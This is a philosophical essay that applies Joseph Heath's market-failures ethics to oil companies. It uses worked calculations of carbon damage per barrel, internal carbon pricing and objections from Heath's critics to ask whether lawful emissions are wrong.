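Joseph Heath argues that societies have competitive markets because competition for profit tends to leave people better off. He concludes that a company may seek profit in ways that contribute to that result, but not in ways that undermine it. He set out this view in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) and revised it in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023).

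### Why competitive markets are efficient

The economic basis of the view is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, according to which a perfectly competitive market always reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome. Perfect competition has demanding conditions. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) lists among them consistent preferences, a market for everything people care about, no trading costs, no power over prices, and no externalities. Buyers and sellers must also know what they are trading.

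The proof is short. Suppose some other outcome would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the goods this person would receive must cost more than the goods they actually bought, or they would have bought the better ones. Everyone else's goods must cost at least as much as what they bought, since otherwise they could have had something just as good with money to spare. Adding up over everybody gives

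value of all goods in the other outcome > value of all goods in the market outcome.

But firms that maximise profit have already chosen the production that is worth most at those prices. No feasible outcome can be worth more, so the supposed improvement is impossible.

The first step of the proof fails when there is an externality. The fishery downstream of the paper mill would pay for cleaner water, but nobody sells it. An outcome with less waste in the water could be better for the fishery without costing more at market prices, so the proof no longer rules out an improvement.

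### An exemption from everyday morality

Competition requires conduct that would be objectionable in most other settings. A company cuts its prices knowing that a rival may go bankrupt, without considering whether the rival needs the customers more. An agreement to stop undercutting each other would be considerate among neighbours, but among companies it is price-fixing, and managers can go to prison for it, as the legal scholar Rauterberg points out in *The Corporation's Place in Society*. Each company gains by cutting its price whatever the others do, so they all end up with less profit than if they had kept prices high, but their customers gain more than the companies lose.

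Heath calls the market a "staged competition", set up because it benefits society. Managers need not have those benefits in mind, just as a defence lawyer can contribute to fair trials by thinking only about the client. Pouryousefi (2023), in a review of *Ethics for Capitalists*, describes the result as a "selective exemption" from ordinary morality, which people accept because they gain more from cooperation when prices are competitive. She objects that Heath gives little evidence that people in general accept it. Heath's fallback is that rules allowing competition have the best consequences, but this justification also makes the exemption depend on what competition achieves.

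The exemption covers a good deal of harm. Endörfer and Larue imagine a grower of red apples, Ann, who has no savings and starves when blue apples come into fashion. Economists call a loss like hers a pecuniary externality, because it comes about through a change in prices. It does not make the market inefficient, since buyers gain whatever sellers lose from a lower price. Endörfer and Larue think harm this severe needs a better justification than efficiency, and Heath's main answer is that governments can redistribute income. The exemption extends only to losses of this kind, so it allows an oil company to ruin a competitor by pumping oil more cheaply, but not to damage a stranger's crops.

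### Where the exemption ends

If efficiency justifies the exemption, the exemption no longer applies when the conditions for efficiency are not met. The mill's last 30 tonnes of paper earn it $435 but cost the fishery $900, so competing for that $435 benefits society no more than theft would.

Heath's 2014 rule restricts companies to strategies "that would be permissible under conditions of perfect competition". He derives more specific instructions from the conditions of the theorem, including one to "minimize negative externalities". He expects governments to correct most market failures, but, as Endörfer and Larue quote him, the law is "a somewhat blunt instrument", because regulators lack information and enforcement is expensive. Where the law leaves a market failure uncorrected, he thinks companies should behave as though the market were perfectly competitive.

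The 2023 version applies four duties to anyone who trades, not only to managers. Companies must avoid anti-competitive practices, must not create or exploit customers' ignorance, must not make contracting more expensive, and must refrain from producing negative externalities, "or at least minimize" them. The quoted phrase allows for the possibility that a company may be unable to avoid externalities altogether, but it doesn't specify how far the company has to reduce them.

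The same book lists decisions that companies may make out of pure self-interest, including how much to produce. For the paper mill, this permission conflicts little with the duty to minimise externalities, since the mill could filter its waste without cutting output. But nearly all the damage from oil depends on how much of it people burn, so an oil company that may produce as much as it likes has no serious duty to minimise externalities. Both the permission and the duty are meant to promote efficiency, and unlimited production is efficient only if the price covers the damage, so the duty should take priority.

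### The case against lawful emissions

Heath's view supports the following argument about an oil company that obeys the law and sells as much as it profitably can.

1. A company may set aside ordinary moral duties in pursuit of profit only where competition for profit leads to efficient outcomes.
2. Competition does not lead to efficient outcomes where companies impose large costs on outsiders and nobody pays for them.
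3. A company must therefore refrain from producing such costs, or at least minimise them, even if the law allows them.
4. The oil company's business causes climate damage that is mostly unpriced, and part of its profit depends on this.
5. The oil company therefore acts wrongly if it simply sells as much as it profitably can.

Rauterberg reaches the same verdict on ExxonMobil, attributing part of its profit to selling products that are "hugely underpriced". The fourth step holds even if one objects that customers, not the company, burn most of the fuel, because the company's wells and refineries also emit greenhouse gases that are mostly unpriced. How to divide responsibility for the emissions from customers' fuel use is a separate question.

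The conclusion implies that what the company does now is wrong, but not what it should do instead. "Minimise" could mean that the company must emit nothing, or that it may emit only where its sales would still be profitable if it paid the social cost of carbon. It could also mean that the company may emit as long as it compensates the victims or offsets its emissions. On the most lenient interpretation, the company only has to support a carbon price and not resist one.

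Read most literally, "refrain" means emitting nothing, but that conflicts with the reason for the rule. Closing the paper mill instead of cutting it back to 50 tonnes a day would save the fishery another $1,500 a day but cost the mill $2,725 in profit, leaving the two together $1,225 worse off. Endörfer and Larue make the same point about a factory on a river, where some pollution may be worth the cheaper goods. Similarly, if every oil company stopped production tomorrow, ambulances and tractors would run out of fuel. Heath's rule, as Rauterberg summarizes it, accordingly forbids pollution only "beyond what is socially desirable".

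**Emitting only what would pay at the social cost of carbon.** On this interpretation a company sells a barrel only if

price ≥ private cost of the barrel + emissions per barrel × social cost of carbon.

In practice this means adopting an internal carbon price, a price per tonne that a firm applies to its own decisions without being required to. The rule is the same efficiency condition as in the paper mill example, but the company applies it itself instead of facing a tax. It also matches Heath's instruction to behave as though the market were perfectly competitive, since in a market without externalities the company would have to pay for the damage. Under an internal price, the company pays no one and keeps its profit on the barrels still worth producing at that price, just as the mill keeps its profit on the first 50 tonnes. Efficiency alone gives no reason to take that profit away.

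**Compensating or offsetting.** The case for compensation comes from another part of Heath's theory. He often defends markets on the ground that everybody gains from exchange, but that isn't true of the sale of a barrel of oil if its emissions harm a farmer in Bangladesh. Economists usually deal with this by adopting a weaker standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. A change meets it if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Rauterberg thinks Heath's theory makes more sense on this standard, because almost every real policy leaves somebody worse off. A company would then owe the farmer nothing on grounds of efficiency.

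Endörfer and Larue disagree with Heath because they think externalities are wrong when they make people worse off without consent or compensation. They propose replacing his rule with a duty not to exploit market failures that foreseeably put severe and unjustifiable burdens on others. Under this duty, a steel mill could pollute the air slightly if the people who breathed it got good jobs in return. Oil companies can seldom claim to offer a similar benefit to the victims of climate change, most of whom live far away or in the future. The duty therefore condemns oil companies at least as clearly as Heath's rule does, but it doesn't give them a numerical target.

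A company that paid for all the damage would end up applying the internal carbon price anyway, because it would lose money on any barrel that failed the test. But it could not pay all the victims, just as it could not bargain with them all. Offsetting, which means paying somebody else to remove or prevent the same amount of emissions, avoids that problem if the offset is genuine. It is efficient if it costs less than the damage it prevents. If a tonne of carbon dioxide would do $190 of damage, removing it for $100 saves $90, while removing it for $600 wastes $410.

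**Supporting a carbon price.** Heath says companies must not oppose regulation that corrects market failures, so they must not resist a carbon price. A carbon price would make every company act as one company would under the internal price. Heath also suggests that managers in an industry might trust each other enough to agree to stop exploiting a market failure. Rauterberg doubts that such agreements would last, because each company would be tempted to break them and less scrupulous newcomers would enter the market. An agreement among oil companies to sell less would also look very much like price-fixing. A carbon price would not depend on trust between companies, because a government can enforce it on all of them.

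Supporting a carbon price is not enough. Heath says other people's failure to meet their obligations does not cancel one's own, and he meant his rules for cases the law has not dealt with. A company that campaigns for a carbon tax while selling as much oil as it can is still profiting from the market failure it wants the government to correct.

The internal carbon price fits Heath's reasoning best. Political support is the way to extend it to companies that would not adopt it voluntarily. Compensation may also be owed, but the argument for it depends more on consent or fairness than on efficiency.

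### A barrel of oil at $190 a tonne

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* shows how to work out the emissions from a barrel. Crude oil contains 5.80 million British thermal units of heat per barrel and 20.31 kilograms of carbon per million units. Each kilogram of carbon produces 44/12 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so burning the barrel releases

5.80 × 20.31 × 44/12 ≈ 432 kilograms,

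or 0.43 tonnes. At $190 a tonne, the Biden administration's figure, that does about $82 of damage. The calculation assumes that all the carbon burns, although some oil ends up in plastics and asphalt. On the other hand, the $190 is for a tonne emitted in 2020 and in 2020 dollars, so the figure for a barrel sold today should be higher.

Brent crude, the international benchmark, settled at $91.63 on 4 December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). The damage from a barrel is therefore nearly as large as its price. Prices have been unusually volatile, ranging in 2026 from $59.96 in January to $118.35 in March, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). In 2025, Brent's monthly average fell from $79 in January to $63 in December, according to the US Energy Information Administration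 (EIA) in *Crude oil prices fell in 2025 amid oversupply* (2026). At those prices, the damage from a barrel was larger than the whole price, and so larger than any profit a producer could have made on it.

Profits per barrel are much smaller than the price. In 2024, ExxonMobil produced roughly 4.3 million barrels a day, counting gas as the amount of oil with the same energy content. It earned about $25 billion after tax from that production, or about $16 a barrel, in a year when Brent averaged around $80. Profits are probably higher at the current price, but $82 is about five times the 2024 profit per barrel.

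This does not show that every barrel should stay in the ground, because comparing damage with profit leaves out what customers gain. The test is whether the price covers both the private cost and the damage. At a price of $91.63, a barrel passes only if the company can produce and ship it for less than $10, which is possible at few fields outside the Persian Gulf.

However, if every producer applied the test, less oil would reach the market and the price would rise. Suppose a field produces oil for $40 a barrel, or $122 with the damage included. It fails the test at today's price. If the price rose to $130, it would pass, since some customers would value the oil at more than its full cost. Heath's instruction to behave as though the market were perfect suggests using the higher price. But nobody can observe that price, and a barrel sells today for $30 less than its full cost. Endörfer and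 Larue therefore raise a serious objection when they argue that companies would have to know prices that only a perfect market could reveal.

The most expensive fields, which only just break even now, would fail at either price, because customers would use less oil if it cost more and the price would rise by less than the full $82. The clearest practical instruction for an oil company is therefore not to develop new high-cost fields.

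The size of the damage is also uncertain, with published estimates ranging from $28 to over $500 a barrel. Endörfer and Larue argue that Heath's rules lose their force if companies cannot reach the efficient outcome even by following them. The paper mill example suggests that this standard is too strict. If the mill guessed that each tonne of paper did $20 of damage instead of the true $30, it would cut its output to 60 tonnes and achieve $410 of the possible $465 gain. A guess of $60 would still give a slightly better result than ignoring the damage, but a higher guess would give a worse one. A company that is unsure therefore has good reason to use a moderate estimate rather than zero.

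A harder objection, which Endörfer and Larue attribute to the business ethicist Jeffrey Moriarty, is that real markets have many failures at once. Correcting one does not always make the outcome more efficient, because two failures may partly cancel out. For example, the oil producers' cartel OPEC holds back output to raise the price, which also reduces emissions. Fuel taxes have the same two effects. Germany has long taxed petrol at about 65 euro cents a litre, or more than €100 a barrel. That tax also has to cover accidents, congestion and wear on the roads, but a company whose oil goes to German drivers has a better defence than one whose oil goes to countries with low fuel taxes or subsidies. These complications could justify an internal price well below $190 for some sales, but they do not justify ignoring the damage everywhere.

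### The company's own emissions

An oil company might accept all this but say that it should answer only for its own operations. Much less data exists on each company's emissions per barrel, because many companies do not report them. In *Global carbon intensity of crude oil production* (2018), Mohammad Masnadi and colleagues estimated a world average of 10.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of oil, or about 0.063 tonnes a barrel. This covers all emissions up to the refinery gate, including methane leaks and flaring.

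| Emissions counted | Tonnes per barrel | Damage at $66 a tonne | Damage at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the oil | 0.43 | $28 | $82 |
| Producing the oil and bringing it to the refinery | 0.063 | $4 | $12 |

The $12 is about three-quarters of ExxonMobil's 2024 profit per barrel. ExxonMobil's own emissions may differ from the world average, so this shows only the rough size of the cost. Counting only the company's own operations would reduce its bill by more than 85 percent, but the bill would still be substantial.

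Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, made the same kind of calculation for about 15,000 listed companies. They multiplied each company's direct emissions by $190 a tonne to get its "corporate carbon damages", then divided that figure by its operating profit or sales. Their 2019 data covered more than 80 percent of the value of the world's stock markets, according to Chicago Booth's *Corporate Carbon Emissions Equated to 44 Percent of Profits*. Most companies did not report their emissions, so the study relied mostly on estimates by Trucost, a commercial data provider.

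On average, companies' carbon damages equalled about 44 percent of operating profit and 3.1 percent of revenue. A minority of heavy emitters caused most of the damage, and the median was only 3.6 percent of profit (University of Mannheim, 2023). Four industries (utilities, materials, energy and transport) caused 89 percent of the damage. Borenstein (2023) reports in *If companies had to pay for their carbon emissions* that average damages were more than twice profits for utilities and exceeded profits in the other three industries. For banks and insurers, they were below 1 percent of profits.

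The result for energy companies is striking because it excludes emissions from the fuel their customers burn. It is also worse than the rough figures for ExxonMobil, probably because oil was cheaper in 2019 and because the industry includes refiners and others with high emissions and thin margins. If these companies had to pay for the damages, they would raise their prices and their customers would bear part of the cost, so damages above profits do not mean that they would all close. Greenstone and colleagues caution that their data cannot be used to divide responsibility between companies and consumers.

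The economists Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor estimated companies' carbon burdens, meaning the present value of the damage from their future emissions, and compared them with the companies' market values. Counting only direct emissions, the US energy industry's burden was about 1.06 times its market value, according to Chicago Booth. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that 13 percent of US companies had a burden larger than their market value on direct emissions alone, and 77 percent did with indirect emissions included. Part of that increase comes from counting the same emissions more than once. The emissions from a flight count towards the airline, the refinery and the oil company, so they cannot each owe the full amount.

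Greenstone and his colleagues also found large differences between companies in the same industry. Among diesel railways, damages were 31 percent of profit for heavy emitters and 14.7 percent for light ones. They calculated that if every company above its industry's median came down to that median, total direct emissions would fall by 70 percent. EPIC's *How much do greenhouse gas emissions coming from corporate activities cost society?* gives a later figure of 49 percent, perhaps because it uses medians for narrower sub-industries.

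A company can use such comparisons to judge whether it has minimised its own emissions. Masnadi and colleagues found roughly a sixfold difference between the countries with the cleanest and dirtiest oil production, so many producers could cut their emissions substantially without leaving the oil business. Part of the difference comes from geology, which companies can't change, but much of it comes from flaring gas that they could capture. Stopping flaring would remove some of the $12 of damage in the table, but none of the $82.

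## Whether an oil company could meet that duty

Most philosophers accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, a principle known as "ought implies can". Several of Heath's critics argue that his rules violate it. An oil company that applied an internal carbon price would have to decide what the price should be, and trust that using it would do some good in a market with many other defects. It would also have to give up sales that its rivals would gladly make, and at a high enough price it would have to give up most of its business.

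### Knowing how much pollution is right

Endörfer and Larue imagine a firm that saves money by dumping toxic waste in a river, which harms its own customers downstream. The firm can't just aim for zero pollution, because some pollution may be worth the cheaper goods. To find the efficient amount, it would have to know how much pollution its customers would accept in exchange for a given benefit. It could offer to pay them for putting up with the waste, but without a working market in pollution it would probably offer too much or too little.

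Much of this difficulty disappears once someone has estimated the damage in money. The paper mill could find its efficient output by comparing the $30 of damage per tonne with its own costs and the price of paper. A published social cost of carbon gives an oil company the equivalent figure. In one respect carbon is easier to deal with than river waste, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, whereas the harm from river waste depends on who lives downstream.

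Mejia and Mass (2024) object in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists* that few managers have enough training in economics and philosophy to recognise a wrongful market failure. That may be true of managers in general, but large oil companies employ many economists, and climate change is the textbook example of a market failure. Mejia and Mass also note Heath's concession that his account works best for commodity markets, which include the market for crude oil.

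The company still has to choose among the published figures. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, points out that a theory can leave managers without guidance even when they have all the relevant facts. The choice of discount rate seems to be such a case, because it is partly ethical and can't be settled by efficiency.

Bennett thinks managers in this position should look for democratic guidance wherever they can, from governments or from public debate. An American company could once have used the official figure of $190 a tonne, but the US government no longer has one. Germany's environment agency recommended €300 a tonne for 2024 with a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, and €880 with none. A company that sells oil in both countries would get no single figure from the two governments, and most of the people its emissions harm can't vote in either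 country.

Some decisions come out the same whichever figure the company uses. Suppose it expects oil to sell for $65 a barrel over the life of a new field. At $66 a tonne, the DICE figure, a barrel does about $28 of damage, so the field passes the test only if it can produce for less than $37 a barrel. A field that costs $50 a barrel fails even on this low estimate, so its managers can't appeal to uncertainty about the figure. The choice of figure matters much more for a field that could produce for $20 a barrel, which passes at any carbon price below about $104 a tonne and fails above it.

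### Several market failures at once

Moriarty objects that correcting one market failure may not help while others remain. This objection draws on the general theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956.

In *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, Steinberg (2017) uses the theory to argue against Heath. Steinberg argues that the conditions of perfect competition do not hold, and that in an imperfect market, satisfying as many of the remaining conditions as possible is not the way to get the most efficient result. Steinberg concludes that Heath's approach cannot provide any substantive ethical guidance.

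In Moriarty's version, as Blunden (2021) explains it in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, the rules seem to lose their justification if following them sometimes makes the economy less efficient.

Heath thinks Moriarty has been distracted by a rare case, and cites the advice given to medical students to think of horses rather than zebras when they hear hoofbeats. Bennett quotes Heath as saying, "When firms produce pollution, it's almost always bad." Blunden defends Heath on similar grounds, arguing that the link between avoiding market failures and efficiency is an empirical generalisation, and that hardly any rule in applied ethics works in every case. This seems a good answer to Steinberg, because a rule that usually improves matters still gives guidance.

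Bennett says oil may be an unusual case, because OPEC's high prices partly make up for the missing carbon price. Suppose a barrel costs $40 to produce and does $82 of damage, so that the efficient price is $122. A cartel that raises the price to $92 brings it closer to that level. If its members competed honestly and the price fell to $40, people would burn oil that was worth only $40 to them at a total cost of $122. Bennett concludes that the world would probably be worse off if oil producers had refused, for ethical reasons, to form a cartel. Heath's rule against exploiting market power is therefore a bad one for this market, at least while carbon has no price.

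His rule about externalities holds up better. Leaving a barrel in the ground produces a net benefit of

private cost + damage − value to the buyer.

A barrel is worth the market price plus any fuel tax to a buyer who is only just willing to pay for it. The market price already includes whatever the cartel has added, so a company that compares price with full cost accounts for the cartel without having to study it. In the example, the benefit of not selling the barrel is $40 + $82 − $92, or $30. A fuel tax of $20 a barrel would reduce that benefit to $10, and with a tax above $30 it would be better to sell the oil. Fuel taxes are public, so a company can make this correction, although it should leave out the part of the tax that pays for roads and accidents. The calculation assumes that no other producer replaces the barrel, which is open to a separate objection.

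### Rivals that charge themselves nothing

Heath admits that a firm that was alone in following his rules would be "quickly eliminated from the marketplace". He still thinks the rules bind such a firm, but he allows for weaker ones where many firms don't comply. As Endörfer and Larue describe the procedure, if too few firms will follow the best rules, one looks for the best rules given that fact, and repeats the search if too few will follow those. For oil companies, the sequence might start with an internal carbon price equal to the full social cost of carbon, then move down to a price that competitors might plausibly match, and then to a promise to stop flaring.

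Endörfer and Larue object that Heath says very little about when a further step is justified. After enough steps, the rules could let companies keep exploiting market failures simply because they are unwilling to stop. They suggest that Heath may already have taken one such step when he wrote that ordinary exchanges show the value of markets by benefiting both sides. By that standard, selling petrol is acceptable, because the driver and the oil company both gain and the people harmed by the emissions are not part of the exchange.

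The principle that ought implies can suggests a limit on how far the duty can be weakened. It excuses companies only from what they are unable to do. A weaker rule is reasonable if competitors' conduct makes the stricter one unworkable, but a company's own reluctance does not justify weakening it.

Competition also restricts an oil producer less than one might expect. A carmaker that passed an internal carbon price on to its customers would lose some of them to cheaper brands. But crude oil sells at a world price, so a producer with an internal carbon price still gets the same price per barrel as its rivals. Because the company doesn't actually pay the internal price to anyone, it loses only the profit on the barrels it gives up, and that profit is smallest on the barrels that cost the most to produce.

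Cutting output from 80 tonnes to 70 costs the paper mill $45 a day and saves the fishery $300. Cutting the next ten tonnes costs the mill $145, and the ten after that $245, while each cut saves the fishery another $300. Competitive pressure might explain why a company stops short of the efficient level, but because the first cuts cost the least, it is a poor explanation for making none.

In later work, Heath treats competitive pressure as at best an excuse. Silver and Garofalo explain in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* that, on the usual distinction, someone with a justification has done nothing wrong, while someone with an excuse has done wrong but should not be blamed for it. They mention Heath's example of American pulp and paper companies, which around 2009 used a loophole that rewarded them for burning more fossil fuel. The companies did this to stave off bankruptcy,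 even though it clearly harmed the environment.

According to Blunden, Heath allows this excuse only for firms that are trying to bring others into compliance, for example by supporting regulation. Much of the oil industry does not meet this condition. BP spent $13 million to defeat a carbon fee in Washington state that its competitors there would also have had to pay, so it could hardly have claimed competitive pressure there as an excuse afterwards.

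Silver and Garofalo base a different account of the excuse on Thomas Hobbes's description of life without a government. They suggest that a company is excused from an obligation when fulfilling it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage, because this endangers its vital interests. Most individuals inside the company cannot use the excuse, and the company itself can use it only if it counts as a kind of person. Even if it does, a competitive disadvantage does not always endanger a company's vital interests. ExxonMobil earned about $25 billion from oil and gas production in 2024, and could have dropped a few marginal projects without endangering its own.

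### When most of the product fails the test

The duty is much harder on a company that would have to give up nearly all its sales. The paper mill loses $435 of its $3,160 daily profit by cutting back to 50 tonnes. An oil company that priced carbon at $190 a tonne could, at the December 2026 oil price, sell only barrels that cost less than $10 to produce. Many existing fields would fail that test, even counting only their running costs because the drilling is already paid for.

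A company can close, so a duty to close is compatible with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Heath's theory also doesn't give companies a right to survive, since it allows them to drive each other into bankruptcy. A company whose customers would not pay the full cost of its product would also fail in the perfect market that Heath tells managers to imitate.

Treating a threat to survival as a complete excuse also has a perverse result. A mill with a minor waste problem would have to clean up because it could afford to, while a company whose entire output did more harm than good could carry on indefinitely.

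A better use of the excuse is to give such a company time. In *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that world oil production would fall by about 8 percent a year if all investment in existing fields stopped. At that rate, output would halve in just over eight years. A company that stopped investing could use those years to pay its staff and shareholders and plug its wells. Customers need time too, since they can't all replace their cars and boilers at once.

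### How companies use internal carbon prices

Many companies already have an internal carbon price. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, counted 853 in 2020, with another 1,159 planning to adopt one within two years. The median price was $25 a tonne, about an eighth of the $190 figure. Most of these companies use a shadow price, a notional cost that they add when they evaluate an investment. A few charge their own divisions real money, as Microsoft has done since 2012.

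Zhu, Xu and colleagues estimated in *How does internal carbon pricing affect corporate environmental performance?* (2022) that adopting an internal carbon price lowered a company's emissions per employee by 13.5 percent and relative to revenue by 15.9 percent. Companies that adopt a price may have been planning to cut emissions anyway, and either ratio can fall while total emissions grow. Still, this is some evidence that an internal price can change what a company does in its own operations.

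Oil companies mostly use internal carbon prices as forecasts of what governments will charge them. In June 2020, BP raised its assumed carbon price for 2030 from $40 to $100 a tonne and announced that it would write off up to $17.5 billion of assets. It had also lowered its forecast of the oil price, which may account for most of the loss in value. Prices like BP's usually apply only to the company's own emissions. At $100 a tonne, the emissions from producing an average barrel add about $6 to its cost, while including those from burning it would add another $43.

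People may learn little about a company's decisions from its published carbon price, as a lawsuit against ExxonMobil showed. In 2018, New York's attorney general accused the company of telling investors that it planned for carbon costs of up to $80 a tonne while using lower figures to evaluate some projects, including oil sands in Canada. ExxonMobil replied that it used the higher figure to forecast how climate policy would affect demand for oil, and the lower ones to estimate the taxes that a particular project would pay. None of these figures was meant to measure the harm done by the oil. The judge found for ExxonMobil in December 2019 because the state had not proved that investors were misled.

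### A carbon tax that raises profit

A company may also have a selfish reason to charge itself for carbon. *Self-Imposed Carbon Taxes* (Marshall and Parra, 2026) models a polluting firm that competes with a carbon-free rival. The two sell similar but not identical products, and each customer buys from one or the other. The polluting firm's headquarters first sets a carbon tax on its sales division. The division and the rival then choose their prices, each to maximise its own profit.

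The division treats the tax as a cost and raises its price. The rival knows this, so it can charge more too. The polluting firm loses some customers but earns more from those who stay, and the tax stays within the firm because it goes to headquarters. Marshall and Parra prove that a small tax of this kind always raises the firm's total profit in their model.

Suppose there are 1,000 customers, production costs nothing, each unit sold by the polluting firm emits a tonne, and both firms would charge $100 without the tax. The most profitable internal tax is then $75 a tonne.

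| | No internal tax | Internal tax of $75 |
|---|---|---|
| Polluting firm's price | $100 | $150 |
| Rival's price | $100 | $125 |
| Polluting firm's customers | 500 | 375 |
| Polluting firm's profit | $50,000 | $56,250 |
| Rival's profit | $50,000 | $78,125 |

Emissions fall by a quarter, and customers pay $34,375 more in total. The firm has reduced one market failure, its pollution, by exploiting another, its power over prices. In this example, the change is still an improvement overall if a tonne of emissions does more than $12.50 of damage, because the benefit of lower emissions then outweighs the loss to customers who end up with a product they like less. This is another second-best case, in which Heath's rule about market power conflicts with his rule about externalities.

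The tax does not depend on how much damage the emissions do, however. Headquarters would choose $75 whether a tonne did $1 of harm or $1,000, because the figure depends only on how readily customers switch between the two products. If the firm found a way to emit half as much per unit, it would double the tax per tonne.

Marshall and Parra also consider a technology that would eliminate the firm's emissions. The internal tax makes the division want to buy the technology, but headquarters may prefer to keep the emissions because taxing them softens competition. In some cases, headquarters therefore lowers the tax just enough to stop the division from investing.

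The model probably explains little about oil producers. Customers can hardly tell one company's crude from another's, and the main competitors also sell oil, so a producer that raised its price above the world level would lose nearly all its buyers. The argument fits companies with distinctive products better. It also suggests that an internal carbon price is weak evidence that a company is trying to pay for the harm it causes.

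### The retreat from transition plans

In 2020, BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. It weakened the target to 25 percent in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. Under the new plan, it would spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas, reduce its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year, and produce between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2030. In January 2026, BP warned of write-downs of $4 billion to $5 billion, mostly in its low-carbon businesses.

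Other companies moved in the same direction. In February 2025 Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled producer, halved its planned spending on renewable and low-carbon energy and dropped its goal of devoting half its investment to them by 2030. That March, Shell said it would increase oil and gas production by 1 percent a year until 2030. ExxonMobil had planned to spend up to $30 billion on lower-emission projects by 2030, but reduced this to about $20 billion in December 2025.

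BP's case gives some support to the worry about competition. Its shares had done worse than those of its rivals, and the hedge fund Elliott Management had bought about 5 percent of the company and was pressing it for higher returns. But BP had made a profit of $8.9 billion in 2024 on its own preferred measure, and was far from the bankruptcy that Heath's paper companies faced.

Heath's duty also doesn't require an oil company to build wind farms. Several of these projects earned poor returns, and a company that is bad at generating electricity may do more good by returning the money to shareholders. Because the duty applies to the oil, a company could meet it by shrinking its oil business without investing in clean energy. The plans to maintain or increase production are therefore much harder to defend than the cuts to low-carbon spending.

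### A duty to avoid foreseeable harm

Endörfer and Larue's alternative to Heath's rule avoids several of these difficulties. It forbids companies to exploit a market failure only if that failure foreseeably puts severe and unjustifiable burdens on others. A company can follow this rule without knowing the efficient amount of pollution or what prices would be in a perfect market. The theory of second best is no objection to it either, because the rule isn't meant to make the economy more efficient.

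The rule covers companies that knew or should have known what they were contributing to. ExxonMobil knew, because its own scientists had predicted the warming accurately. Smaller producers without climate scientists should have known, because the same results were in published journals. Endörfer and Larue include indirect contributions, which seems to cover emissions from the fuel that customers burn, but they do not say how to share the responsibility.

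It is less clear which burdens are unjustifiable. Endörfer and Larue think that companies owe a justification to each individual affected, so showing that total benefits exceed total burdens is not enough. A farmer who loses a harvest to drought can object to the emissions that made the drought worse, but someone in a poor country who depends on diesel for a water pump could object to losing the fuel. An oil company would have to weigh these objections against each other, and it couldn't use the social cost of carbon to do so, because that figure adds everybody's losses together.

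The rule is still fairly easy to apply when a company captures gas that it used to flare, or leaves an expensive new field undeveloped when its customers have other sources of energy, because nobody has a strong complaint against either decision. It is harder to apply to an existing field that supplies a country with few alternatives. Competitive pressure is also a weaker excuse under this rule, since a company's need to keep up with its rivals does little to justify damage to people who get none of the profit.

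## Producers, customers and states as causes of emissions

Most of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning it. An oil company can therefore argue that its customers do most of the damage, because they choose to drive and fly and the company only sells them what they ask for. Customers can answer that they burn only oil that somebody has pumped. Governments are involved too, because they license the pumping and often own the company that does it.

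### Taxing a barrel at the well or at the pump

A carbon tax has much the same effect wherever a government collects it, which makes it hard to settle this by working out whose externality the damage is. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day at $80 each. Buyers use 0.2 million fewer barrels a day for each dollar the price rises, and producers supply 0.3 million fewer for each dollar it falls. Governments then impose a tax of $80 a barrel.

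With the $80 tax, buyers pay $128 a barrel, which is $48 more than before, and producers keep $48, which is $32 less. Buyers then use 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 million fewer barrels, and producers supply 0.3 × 32 = 9.6 million fewer, so the market balances. If the government taxes producers, they sell oil at $128 and pay $80 in tax. If it taxes refineries, they buy oil at $48, pay the tax and sell at $128 (ignoring the cost of refining). If it taxes drivers, they pay $48 for the oil and $80 in tax at the pump. In all three cases, the same amount of oil stays in the ground, and buyers and producers bear the same shares of the cost.

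A carbon tax is easier to collect at wells and refineries than from drivers, who are far more numerous, but it then also falls on oil that ends up in plastics unless the government refunds it. Where the tax is collected also affects which country gets the revenue, since exporters such as Saudi Arabia would collect a tax at the well and importers such as Germany would collect one at the pump. These differences don't show who does wrong when there is no tax.

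Efficiency requires only that somebody take the damage into account once. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $40 to produce, does $82 of damage and is worth $130 to a driver. The full cost is $122, so the sale is worth making. If the company refuses to sell for less than $122, the price already covers the damage and the driver should buy. But if a conscientious driver adds another $82 for the damage, the barrel seems to cost $204 and the sale falls through. Either the company or the driver could account for the damage, and efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

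Under Heath's more general rule that firms may use only strategies permissible under perfect competition, an oil company can't limit its duty to refrain from producing externalities to its own wells and refineries. With the tax at the pump, producers in the example would receive $48, so oil that costs $60 to extract would stay in the ground. A company that sells such oil at $80 today profits from the missing tax, even if drivers should pay it.

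### Heath on who is to blame

Heath has written about blame for climate change mainly on blogs. On the blog In Due Course, which he wrote with other Canadian academics, he criticised Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*. Klein argues that an elite with a hold over politics and the media blocks action on climate change because it would lose from such action. Heath prefers a simpler explanation, that climate change is a collective action problem. Everybody would be better off if everybody emitted less, but each person gains by carrying on as before, because most of the harm from their emissions falls on others.

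Heath thinks Klein treats ordinary people as innocent, and he objects that "the people are not innocent". He mentions rural Ontarians who campaign against wind turbines, and a house for sale whose owners, judging by the garage, had hobbies that burned a lot of fuel. He doubts that such people would vote for the changes that climate policy requires. In Due Course's *Hobbes's difficult idea* makes a similar complaint about Oreskes and Conway, who blame inaction on a pro-market ideology. Heath thinks people can understand the danger perfectly well and still do nothing, since no individual has much reason to act alone.

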